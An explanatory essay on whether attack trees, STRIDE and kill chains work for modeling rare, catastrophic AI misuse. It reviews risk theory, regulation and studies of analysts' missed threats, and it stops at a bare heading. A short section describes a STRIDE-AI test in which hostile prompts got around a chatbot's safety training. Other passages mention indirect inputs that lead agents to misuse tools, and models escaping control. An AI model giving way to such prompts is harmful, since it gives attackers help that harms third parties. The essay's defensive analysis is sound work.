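# Do Cybersecurity Threat Modeling Methods Work for Rare, Catastrophic AI Misuse?

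## What would it mean for a threat modeling method to work here?

Threat modeling is the practice of working out in advance who might cause harm, how, and against what target, so that someone can act first. It is best known in computer security, which has several standard methods: attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller goals; STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat; kill chains, which divide an attack into stages; and adversary emulation, in which testers imitate a known attacker. AI developers, researchers and regulators have adopted these methods, or similar ones, to address the risk of people using AI systems to kill many others or do enormous damage. Analysts can learn from computer attacks because they happen every day, but catastrophic misuse of AI has rarely or never happened. Whether the methods work for this problem depends partly on what people expect them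 to do.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

In software security, threat modeling starts from a design. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, written by a group of practitioners, defines it as analyzing "representations of a system" to bring out concerns about security and privacy. The analyst asks what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The output is a list of threats that engineers use to change the design. This assumes that the system exists, at least on paper, and that the analysts can change it.

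AI safety researchers usually use the term "threat model" more loosely. *Threat Models*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum much used in the field, defines it as a story of how a particular risk plays out. In his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked for both an account of how people come to build very powerful AI and an account of how that AI leads to existential catastrophe. He added that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either. These threat models have no system diagram. They describe future events, including technology that nobody has built, and Shah's version does not require a human attacker.

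Misuse lies between these two senses. It has an attacker, as in computer security, but most of the steps leading to harm happen in the outside world, where the AI developer has little control. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines risk modeling as tracing the steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimating how likely and how bad each path is. Threat modeling is the branch of risk modeling that deals with an adversary who intends the harm.

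The confusion of terms has reached regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, deliberately uses the phrase "risk modelling". Its glossary explains that people often use "threat modelling" interchangeably with this phrase, but that "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Elsewhere, people still mix the two senses. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, recommends "threat modeling to identify vulnerabilities", which is the software sense.

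Misuse, in which a person uses a working AI system to harm somebody else, also differs from an attack on the system itself, such as stealing a model from its developer's servers. Developers who sign the European Commission's code take on separate duties for each. To guard against theft and unauthorized access, they must state which attackers they mean to withstand. These include outsiders roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no prior access. For misuse, they must assess the risk that their models enable large-scale cyberattacks or attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

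Protecting the servers is ordinary computer security, and the ordinary methods should suit it. The harder case is a model helping someone cause a catastrophe. One attack can involve both, since someone may steal a model or defeat its safeguards in order to misuse it. Even then, a complete account of the theft would leave out most of the path to a catastrophe. NIST, the US standards agency, also treats misuse separately. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced a second draft of its guidance on misuse alone, open for comment until March 2025.

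### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

The definition of risk that AI researchers most often borrow comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

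R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

As an invented example, suppose a street has 1,000 houses, and in a normal year burglars try to break into 100 of them, get into 20, and take about $2,000 from each. The base rate, meaning how often a given kind of event has occurred per year or per opportunity, is 20 burglaries per 1,000 houses a year, or 2%. Each house also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being burned down by an intruder, at a cost of $400,000.

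| Scenario | Chance per house per year | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burglary | 0.02 | $2,000 | $40 |
| Burglary with fire | 0.0001 | $400,000 | $40 |

Half of the expected loss comes from an event that happens about once in ten years across the whole street. That half is the tail risk, the part of expected harm that comes from rare, extreme outcomes. An insurer who looked only at last year's claims would probably miss it.

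The last column also shows why Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common formula "risk is probability times consequence". The two products are equal, but no householder would call the two events the same. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence, and to draw it as a curve showing the chance of losing at least a given amount. For a house on this street, the chance of losing $2,000 or more is 2.01% a year, and the chance of losing $400,000 or more is 0.01%. The average loss of $80 a year does not show either figure. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, argues in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) that an average is not enough for anyone who minds extreme losses more than ordinary ones, and that leaving a rare but grave event out of the calculation should be an explicit choice.

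Now suppose a cheap lock-opening gadget comes on the market, and burglars succeed in 30 attempts out of 100 instead of 20. The risk without the gadget is the baseline risk, and the increase the gadget causes is the uplift. Here the uplift is ten percentage points in the burglars' chance of success. A gadget could also provide uplift by helping burglars make more attempts, work faster, or steal more. Developers and researchers discuss AI misuse in the same terms, with AI in place of the gadget.

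Even the street example has two difficulties. First, every burglar may own the gadget after a few years, and then nobody can observe the burglary rate without it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, expect this to happen with AI as attackers absorb it into their work in ways that outsiders cannot see. Researchers might then have to measure uplift through experiments with recruited participants. Second, the ten extra burglaries are almost no evidence about fires. The gadget may have made arson more likely or made no difference, and we can't tell which from one year's records of one street.

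Kaplan and Garrick explain how to put a number on something that has never happened by distinguishing probability from frequency. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, like the 2% above. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief, and it is the right tool when data are lacking. Paté-Cornell describes the usual way of estimating one, which is to break the event into parts about which something is known and combine them by the rule p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). The "given A" matters because the parts may be related. Suppose a burglar can open each of two locks one time in ten. He will open both one time in a hundred if the locks are unrelated, but one time in ten if the same trick opens both. How good the estimate is therefore depends on what the analyst knows about the parts and the links between them.

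The same paper distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of danger, from risk, which includes the chance that the danger turns into harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard to everyone, but the risk is great for someone crossing it in a rowboat and small for passengers on a liner. In these terms, an AI model that does well on a test of biological knowledge is a hazard. Jackson and colleagues and Touzet and colleagues both insist that capabilities are sources of risk and should not be mistaken for the risk itself, which also depends on who wants to do harm, what else they need and what stands in their way.

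### How much harm is catastrophic?

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law on developers of the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The law is often summarized as setting a line at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its wording is a little wider than that because it includes serious injuries, but in other respects it is much narrower.

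It is narrower because the harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or escaped the control of its developer or user. A thousand separate frauds totaling $1 billion would not qualify. A $2 billion cyberattack in which a criminal gang closely directed the AI at each step apparently would not qualify either, although it is plainly catastrophic misuse in the everyday sense. The figures are therefore useful for judging how large a catastrophe must be, but the list of conduct is a less reliable guide to which kinds of misuse should count.

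The law also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that anyone could already find, in substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

The threshold of 50 people is arbitrary. An analysis written for the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that used 100. The threshold also marks only where the tail begins, since an incident that injures 51 people and one that kills a million both exceed it. The probability of crossing it is therefore one point on Kaplan and Garrick's curve, and a method that estimated only that point would leave out most of what a government would want to know.

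### A duty to use the best method, and no agreement on which it is

Practice is ahead of theory for both attackers and developers. Criminals actively use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, so analysts have incidents to study. For biological weapons, they have test results instead. Several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

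European regulators have made modeling a partial obligation, since developers must either follow the Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or show in some other way that they comply with the underlying law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the law's rules for such models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026.

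Developers who sign the code commit to modeling each systemic risk (a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models) with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but it names no method. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is in this field, so developers are committing to a standard that specialists have not agreed on. The code also accepts results in different forms, including a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate".

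### Four jobs

Much of the disagreement about whether threat modeling "works" comes from treating it as one task. The European Commission's code roughly divides it into four tasks, and each needs its own standard of success.

A method may list the ways harm could occur. It succeeds if it misses no important route, which is hard to check because an omission goes unnoticed until someone exploits it. Critics of a large reactor safety study said they worried less about the accidents it listed than about those its engineers had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism and suggested adding an "other" entry to every list, with its own probability. This forces the analyst to state how complete the list is, but it does not identify the missing scenarios. Where attackers can look for routes that defenders have overlooked, the "other" entry may deserve a large share of the total probability.

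Estimating or ranking the listed scenarios is a separate job. Estimates for common events can be tested for calibration, meaning that events an analyst gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. Nobody can run that test on an event expected once in a thousand years. Such an estimate can only be checked indirectly, by comparing its parts with data or testing the same experts on questions whose answers can be checked. Ranking requires less accuracy, because the order stays the same if every estimate is too high by the same factor. That order may be all a developer needs to decide which safeguard to build first, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether the risk is acceptable.

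Another task is testing defenses. Signatories of the code must evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, and their safeguards must withstand people trying to get around them. Such a test succeeds when it exposes failures that a real attacker would also find, and this doesn't require estimating how likely an attack is. When testers find nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have been less skilled or less patient than a real attacker.

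The fourth job is to update the threat model as evidence arrives. Signatories commit to monitoring their models after release, taking account of serious incidents and near misses, and reviewing their safety frameworks at least once a year. When events are rare, the main danger is assuming that a system is safe because no disaster has happened yet. Paté-Cornell cites the 2010 BP accident in the Gulf of Mexico, which followed several near misses. The crew hoped that because the well had not yet failed catastrophically, it would not do so on their watch. A method does this job well if its users decide beforehand which observations would raise or lower their estimates, and by roughly how much.

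A method that does one of these jobs well may still do the others poorly. Testing every part of a system can show which weaknesses an attacker could exploit, but not how many attackers to expect. Similarly, decades of incident data can support precise estimates of losses from ordinary attacks without revealing that a particular system has an obvious weakness.

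## How do attack trees and STRIDE work, and what do analysts miss when they use them?

Attack trees and STRIDE are mainly tools for listing the ways harm could occur, the first of the four jobs. Analysts start an attack tree with an attacker's goal and a STRIDE analysis with a diagram of a system. The standard accounts of both date from 1999.

### How an attack tree works

Security analysts took the idea for attack trees from safety engineering. An engineer draws a fault tree by putting an accident at the top and tracing its possible causes downward. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces one for a salt mine that stores radioactive waste, with causes ranging from a badly sealed shaft to a meteorite. Threat trees in security also have a feared event at the root, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams. In an attack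 tree, the root is an attacker's goal.

The best-known example comes from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. In *Attack Trees* (1999), he considered a burglar who wants to open a safe. With some labels filled in from the copy of the diagram in McDermott (2000), the tree looks like this:

- Open the safe
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe improperly, so that it opens easily later
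  - Learn the combination
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner
      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop: listen to a conversation AND get the owner to say the combination

Most of the branches are alternatives, which Schneier calls OR nodes. Eavesdropping is an AND node, because the burglar needs both parts. The items at the ends of the branches are called leaves.

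The analyst then gives each leaf a value and works upward. In the simplest version, the values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. With Schneier's illustrative values, the possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

Costs pass up the tree by a different rule. The burglar will choose the cheapest alternative but must pay for every required step, so

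cost(OR) = min(c₁, …, cₙ) and cost(AND) = c₁ + … + cₙ.

Schneier used this rule to find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, which was a $20,000 bribe. He then supposed that the person who knows the combination is better paid, so a bribe would cost $80,000. The cheapest attack would rise only to $60,000, because the burglar would presumably hire thugs to make threats instead.

An analyst can use the same arithmetic to study uplift. Suppose a new tool cuts the cost of making threats from $60,000 to $30,000. The cheapest attack is still the $20,000 bribe, so a burglar who cares only about cost gains nothing from the tool. Similarly, a tool that makes one step under an AND node possible doesn't help while the other step remains impossible. A developer who knows only that an AI model helps with one step of an attack can't tell whether it makes the whole attack easier.

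Attack trees can also show that people are worrying about the wrong weakness. Users of PGP, an email encryption program, often debated how long their encryption keys should be. Schneier's attack tree for PGP showed many ways to read a message without breaking the encryption, so key length hardly mattered.

### One missing leaf

If the analyst had never thought of bribery, nothing in the finished tree would reveal the omission, and the cheapest attack without special equipment would appear to cost $60,000 instead of $20,000. Someone with $50,000 in the safe would conclude that such an attack could not be profitable, when a burglar who used bribery would make $30,000.

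Forgetting an alternative route can only make the target look safer, because an extra option never raises the minimum cost or difficulty of an attack, while forgetting a required step makes the attack look cheaper or easier than it is. Analysts could easily make both errors about a catastrophe that nobody has ever carried out, and they may leave out a difficult step because they have never had to perform it.

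Reusing trees can spread these errors. Schneier recommended building libraries of attack trees, so that someone analyzing an office network could take the final value from the safe's tree without studying safes. This saves a lot of work, but someone who borrows only the $60,000 figure can't tell that the tree omits bribery.

Schneier's remedy was to have someone else add to the tree, then repeat the process, possibly over several months. He admitted that analysts might still forget an attack. Adam Shostack, who led threat modeling work at Microsoft, made checking for completeness a separate step in his book chapter *Attack Trees* (2014). The analyst asks at every node whether it could happen another way, then checks the tree against a library of known attacks, the published literature or STRIDE.

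That check works best when other people have already recorded many attacks. One of Shostack's examples is a tree of financial fraud from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which is based on experience exposing real frauds. Another is a set of trees about attacks on elections, which a university-led team drew to organize its own thinking. Catastrophic AI misuse is closer to the election example, because experts can draw the tree but have few or no cases to compare it with.

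### How STRIDE works

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg proposed STRIDE for Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products* (1999). The article appeared in an internal magazine and was not public for more than a decade, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*. In later practice, the analyst first draws a data flow diagram, which shows the system's processes, its data stores, the flows of data between them, and the "external entities", which are the people and other systems that interact with it from outside. The analyst then uses a table to look up which kinds of threat to consider for each part. The version below follows *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen.

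| Category | What the attacker does | Where the analyst checks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be another user or program | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Flows, stores, processes |
| Repudiation | Acts, and can later deny it | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Sees private information | Flows, stores, processes |
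| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Flows, stores, processes |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers reserved for others | Processes |

For each match, the analyst goes through a checklist of typical threats and writes down those that could apply. The team then chooses a fix. Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), for example, lists access controls and encryption as remedies for information disclosure, and has the team continue until it has dealt with every category for every part of the diagram.

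The number of checks grows quickly. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, one group of students drew an online newspaper system with two processes, one data store, one external entity and six data flows. According to the table, that makes (2 × 6) + (1 × 3) + (1 × 2) + (6 × 3) = 35 combinations to examine, each with its own checklist. Working through them is tedious but useful, because analysts need no special insight to ask whether an outsider could read the fifth data flow. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* concedes that the categories overlap, since someone who gains extra privileges can often use them to tamper with data.

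Like other software threat modeling, STRIDE assumes that the system has a boundary and that its owner can change the design. Kohnfelder and Garg define a threat as a potential occurrence with an undesirable effect on "system resources", such as files or data in transit. They also list problems that software alone cannot solve, including physical security, which designers usually take for granted, and an administrator who turns against the organization.

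If someone pays for access to an AI model, logs in under his own name, asks for help harming other people and gets it, he has impersonated nobody, altered no data and read no private files. The service has stayed up, he has used only the permissions that came with his account, and the developer's logs have recorded everything. By Kohnfelder and Garg's definition, no threat has materialized, because the system is unchanged. Adding the rest of the world to the diagram would hardly help, because the attacker and the victims would both be external entities, and analysts using the table check those only for spoofing and repudiation.

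Attack trees have no such restriction, because the root can be any goal, including harm to people who have never used the system. But analysts have not always chosen them for such problems. One research team working on AI-assisted cyberattacks considered and rejected attack trees, and US analysts of bioterrorism used event trees, which run forward from an initial event.

### Do these methods depend on frequent attacks?

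Attack trees and STRIDE were mostly not designed around everyday attacks, so their origins do little to explain why they might fail for rare catastrophes. Kohnfelder and Garg tell product teams to identify threats from the product's design, before anyone has attacked it. Schneier expects the values on an attack tree's leaves to come from careful research on the safe in his example, and probability is only one of several kinds of value he suggests. The older fault trees were meant for hazards that are too new to assess from direct experience, and Slovic and colleagues explain that engineers use them this way for hazards such as nuclear power.

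Frequent attacks help less directly, by exposing mistakes. If a software team overlooks a common threat, an attacker or a tester will probably find it before long, and the next edition of the checklist can include it. After some years, the checklist includes many threats that other teams missed. But an analyst who overlooks a route to a catastrophe may not find out until the catastrophe happens, if ever.

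The values on the leaves are also harder to establish for catastrophic misuse. A safe manufacturer can pay a locksmith to try to open a safe and time the attempt, but a leaf in a misuse tree may stand for a step that no one has attempted with AI assistance and that no one could lawfully or safely test in full. The value also depends on the attacker. Schneier points out that bored graduate students will usually not resort to bribery or blackmail, that organized criminals may accept prison, and that terrorists may be willing to die. Comparing the cost of an attack with the value of the safe's contents predicts what a thief will do, but it is little help in predicting the behavior of an attacker who doesn't want money.

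If the values are probabilities, dependence between the leaves matters as much as it did for the burglar's two locks. Slovic and colleagues cite a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. Engineers had not separated the cables of several safety systems, so the one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Similarly, an AI model that helps with several steps of an attack could make steps that used to fail for unrelated reasons succeed together.

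### How much do people miss with STRIDE?

Scandariato and colleagues were the first to measure this. They taught STRIDE to 57 final-year master's students in computer science, who used it to analyze an online publishing system for newspapers. In the study's first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. They attended three lectures and a four-hour lab session, then had about ten days to finish at home. Two security experts judged the reports independently and disagreed about fewer than 4% of the 260 threats they reviewed.

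On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, reported 4.9 incorrect ones and overlooked 38.7. Precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of existing threats that the team found, averaged 0.36. Teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour, not counting time spent writing up the results. In the third year, four new teams analyzed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall was 0.31, and they found 0.5 correct threats an hour.

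Individual teams varied widely around these averages. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. The students rated the method easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. For analysts of rare catastrophes, this is perhaps the most worrying result, because people who think they have finished will stop looking for threats.

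Even a recall of 0.36 may overstate how well the teams did. The experts counted omissions against STRIDE's published catalog of threats, so a threat missing from the catalog could not count as overlooked. They also accepted a reported threat as correct only if it clearly matched a catalog entry, so a real but new threat would have counted as an error. The study therefore measured how thoroughly novices apply a list of known threats and not how well they discover unknown ones, which is the harder task in modeling catastrophic misuse.

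The choice of procedure seems to affect recall somewhat. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) divided 110 master's students into 27 teams to analyze a home monitoring system. Fourteen teams examined each part of the diagram separately, and thirteen examined pairs of parts that exchange data. Precision was 0.60 in both groups, but recall was 0.62 for the teams that examined parts separately and 0.49 for the others, a statistically significant difference. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.36, because the researchers compiled a separate list of correct answers for each team's diagram.

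In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students and found no significant difference in precision or productivity. The teams that examined pairs did slightly better, the reverse of the original result. The replication did not test recall, so the only significant overall difference between the variants still comes from a single experiment.

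These participants were all students, and experienced analysts would probably miss less. But experience helps mainly with familiar threats, and nobody has much experience with AI-assisted catastrophes.

### The car that would not start

A better-known experiment tested whether people notice that a tree is incomplete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published it in 1978 and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears*. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

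Other students saw a tree with three of the six main branches removed. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have counted those failures under "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people had fully adjusted | "Other" as estimated |
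|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind". In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but the students added only about six points to "other". They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see, such as the battery, whose share rose from 26% to 43%.

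They described the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students to what the tree left out, but their figures suggest the mechanics did a little better than that. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened tree, although only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment with a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

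One objection is that the participants behaved reasonably. If a researcher hands you a diagram of why cars fail, you may assume that it includes the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how credible the cover story was, and also tested whether people were unsure which branch a cause belonged to. They concluded that the main cause of the error was availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples come easily to mind, and that uncertainty about the branches added to the error.

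This weakens the case for Kaplan and Garrick's proposal to add an "other" entry to every list of scenarios, because the participants had such an entry and badly underestimated how much belonged in it. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore distort both the ranking of the dangers and the estimate of the total risk.

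Availability can also push estimates up. Slovic and colleagues report that discussing an unlikely hazard may make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence, because people can then imagine it more easily. They mention the early debate about recombinant DNA, in which the researchers who raised hypothetical dangers soon regretted it. A team that spends months drawing one vivid route to an AI catastrophe may overestimate how likely that route is and underestimate the routes it left out.

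### Is structure better than brainstorming?

Shostack replies to such criticism that the alternatives are worse. In *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he responds to a demand he heard repeatedly at a meeting on securing AI systems, that analysts should concentrate on the most important threats. He calls this worrisome and possibly dangerous because analysts may prioritize the first threats they think of, stop looking once they have listed a few serious ones, and never return to the rest. He prefers to go through the whole diagram with STRIDE before deciding what to do about each threat. He is more critical of attack trees, arguing that by themselves they record an analysis but don't help the analyst notice another way to reach the goal.

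The evidence for this is suggestive. Microsoft staff found that brainstorming works much better with some structure, according to Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007), but Scandariato and colleagues note that the company had never published figures on STRIDE's effectiveness. Their third-year student teams wrote security requirements before and after using the method. Beforehand, all four teams neglected authentication (verifying who a user is), although the instructors had explicitly asked for it. Afterwards, they covered it thoroughly and even considered how customers could tell the real system from a fake. But the teams might have improved just from looking at the same system a second time, and none of the STRIDE experiments described above included a group that only brainstormed.

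A study of 15 professionals in the automotive industry partly contradicts Shostack. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared ordinary STRIDE, which leaves assessing risk until the end, with a variant called eSTRIDE that considers risk from the start. Participants found threats at the same rate with both methods, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats, while those using STRIDE found more of medium and low priority. Tuma and colleagues also observed that the eSTRIDE users discussed in more detail whether a threat was feasible.

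The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because eSTRIDE is itself a structured method and Shostack objects to prioritizing by instinct before anyone has searched for threats. But the quality of an early ranking depends on how well the team can judge what is serious, and automotive engineers probably have better grounds for that judgment than people ranking catastrophes that have never occurred. For such catastrophes, searching widely first seems wiser, even if it produces many trivial entries.

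Shostack suspects that STRIDE may do no better than brainstorming for threats specific to language models, and he recommends a more specialized catalog. He also says that academic work on the security of these models has focused heavily on model theft, which matters to the companies that build them but perhaps matters less than a model that helps someone plan a mass shooting.

### STRIDE for AI applications

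Recent adaptations have mostly kept the focus on protecting the system. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) gives each of the six categories a new meaning. Spoofing becomes impersonating a trusted model, and tampering becomes corrupting a model or its training data. Repudiation becomes the loss of records that link an output to its source. Information disclosure becomes extracting private training data, and denial of service becomes overloading the computers that run the model. Elevation of privilege becomes getting around the model's safety training.

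They tried the method on a chatbot in a test environment that answered questions about a fictional company's products. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. After they added defenses, the share of successful attacks fell from 80% to 15%. This is useful evidence about protecting a chatbot, though it comes from a single case. The last of the six categories touches on misuse, because someone who wants forbidden help may first have to defeat the safeguards. But the analysis ends when the safeguards fail, so it doesn't cover what the person does with the answer.

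A more serious defect is that their scoring system labels even the largest catastrophe "Low" if it has the lowest likelihood rating. The analyst rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, so such an attack scores only 1 × 5 = 5. The lowest likelihood rating is for attacks that need significant resources and have no publicly available tools. The highest impact rating covers a leak of personal data or a complete bypass of the safeguards, so a leaked customer list and an attack that kills thousands could both receive a 5 for impact.

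Microsoft's security staff reject this kind of multiplication in their 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*. They argue that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood often creates false comfort. In their view, impact should decide which threats get attention, and likelihood should influence only how teams respond. For example, a rare but severe failure might go to a human reviewer, while a frequent one needs an automatic control. They also advise teams to decide early what a system must never do.

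The guidance partly addresses misuse. It lists the safety of users among the things to protect, and it tells analysts to ask what an adversary wants and how the system could help. But its examples of deliberate abuse are mostly attacks on an application or failures within it: extracting sensitive data, making AI agents misuse their tools, triggering harmful actions through indirect inputs, and misleading people who rely on the outputs. A team could follow the guidance and still produce a long, careful threat model without considering harm to people who have no connection to the product.

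Its main argument about scale also applies better to applications than to catastrophes. The argument is that a behavior seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product with users around the world. This is a good reason not to dismiss rare model failures, but it does not establish how often catastrophes will occur, because a dangerous answer is a hazard that may never cause harm.

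## How do kill chains and adversary emulation work, and how far do they depend on past attacks?

Kill chains and adversary emulation rely more on the record of real attacks than attack trees, which analysts can draw even for a target that nobody has attacked. Defenders use kill chains and emulation mostly to test their defenses and to update their understanding of an attacker as evidence arrives.

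### How the kill chain works

The phrase "kill chain" comes from the US military, which divides striking a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The steps form a chain because a failure at any one of them interrupts the whole process. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defense contractor Lockheed Martin used the idea to defend against "advanced persistent threats", well-funded groups that spend years breaking into networks to steal economic or military secrets. They divided such a break-in into seven stages and matched each with possible defenses.

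| Stage | What the attacker does | Example of a defense |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses targets and researches them | Study who visits the organization's website |
| Weaponization | Hides a malicious program in an ordinary-looking file | Monitor the network for known hiding methods |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the victim | Rely on alert staff to report odd messages |
| Exploitation | Uses a software flaw, or a person's trust, to run the program | Install software updates |
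| Installation | Sets up a hidden way back in | Run antivirus software |
| Command and control | Directs the program from outside | Block the connection with a firewall |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data | Keep logs and set up decoy systems |

In an attack tree, the seven stages would sit under a single AND node because the attacker needs all of them. Hutchins and colleagues therefore conclude that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". This is true if the defender blocks a whole stage, but most defenses block only part of one. The groups that Lockheed Martin watched delivered their files by email, through websites and on USB sticks. Delivery is therefore an OR node, and a filter that stops every malicious email still leaves the attacker websites and USB sticks.

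### An attacker who comes back

In the rest of the method, defenders learn from each attempt. Hutchins and colleagues define an "indicator" as any information that objectively describes an intrusion, such as a sender's address, a fingerprint computed from a file, or a pattern of behavior. After an attempt, analysts look for indicators at every stage and set their tools to watch for them. Attackers must reuse some of their tools and equipment to keep costs down, so each attempt should make the next one easier to catch.

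The example comes from Lockheed Martin's own network. On March 3, 2009, five people received an email about an aerospace conference. Its attachment carried a hidden program and exploited a flaw that the software's maker had announced but not yet fixed. A similar email about a missile defense conference arrived the next day, with the same sender's address and the same hidden program. On March 23, a new sender emailed about celebrities without makeup, with an attachment that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. Microsoft did not issue a fix until May 12. The defenders still blocked the email because the attacker had reused a network address from the second attempt and the hidden program from both.

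This campaign is good evidence that defenders can stop a new technique by recognizing the old ones used with it. But it is only one campaign, and the defenders who stopped it chose it as their example. If an attacker had changed everything between attempts, they would have had nothing to match and might never have known about the attacker.

A hypothetical example shows how much the method gains from repeated attacks. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the attacker's chance on the next attempt, the overall chance falls to about 19%. If the attacker tries only once, the chance is 10% in both cases, because the defenders have no earlier attempt to learn from.

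Hutchins and colleagues argue that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage if defenders adapt faster than they do. This assumes that defenders can tolerate the early losses. A company can survive the theft of a document and learn from it, but if the first successful attack kills thousands of people, the lessons come too late to prevent those deaths. The cost argument may also fail, because a group that plans a single attack has less reason to save money by reusing its tools.

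One part of the method, the analysis of failed attacks, does suit rare events. Lockheed Martin's analysts studied emails they had already blocked to work out what would have happened if the defenses had failed. Failed attempts may be the only cases that analysts of catastrophic misuse ever get. But analysts tend to learn only about the early stages from them. The defenders stopped all three attempts in 2009, so they never saw what the intruders would have done at the last stage.

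### Attacks that do not fit the chain

The most common criticism is that the chain is too linear. Microsoft points out in its guide to the model that attackers don't always go through every stage. The stages also describe an attack in which an outsider must get a malicious program across a network's boundary. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, lists insiders and people using stolen passwords among the attackers that the original model cannot detect, in *What is the Cyber Kill Chain?* An employee who already has access to the files can go almost straight to the last stage.

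A paying customer who misuses an AI model resembles the insider in this respect, and may have no network to break into. Analysts using STRIDE would also miss this customer.

Paul Pols proposed the best-known amendment, the Unified Kill Chain, in 2017. It has 18 stages in three groups: gaining a foothold, spreading through the network, and acting on the attacker's objectives. The additional stages better describe what intruders do once they are inside. The model still depends on past cases, since Pols developed it in a master's thesis on the attacks of one hacking group, Fancy Bear, according to Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain*.

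### What gets into ATT&CK

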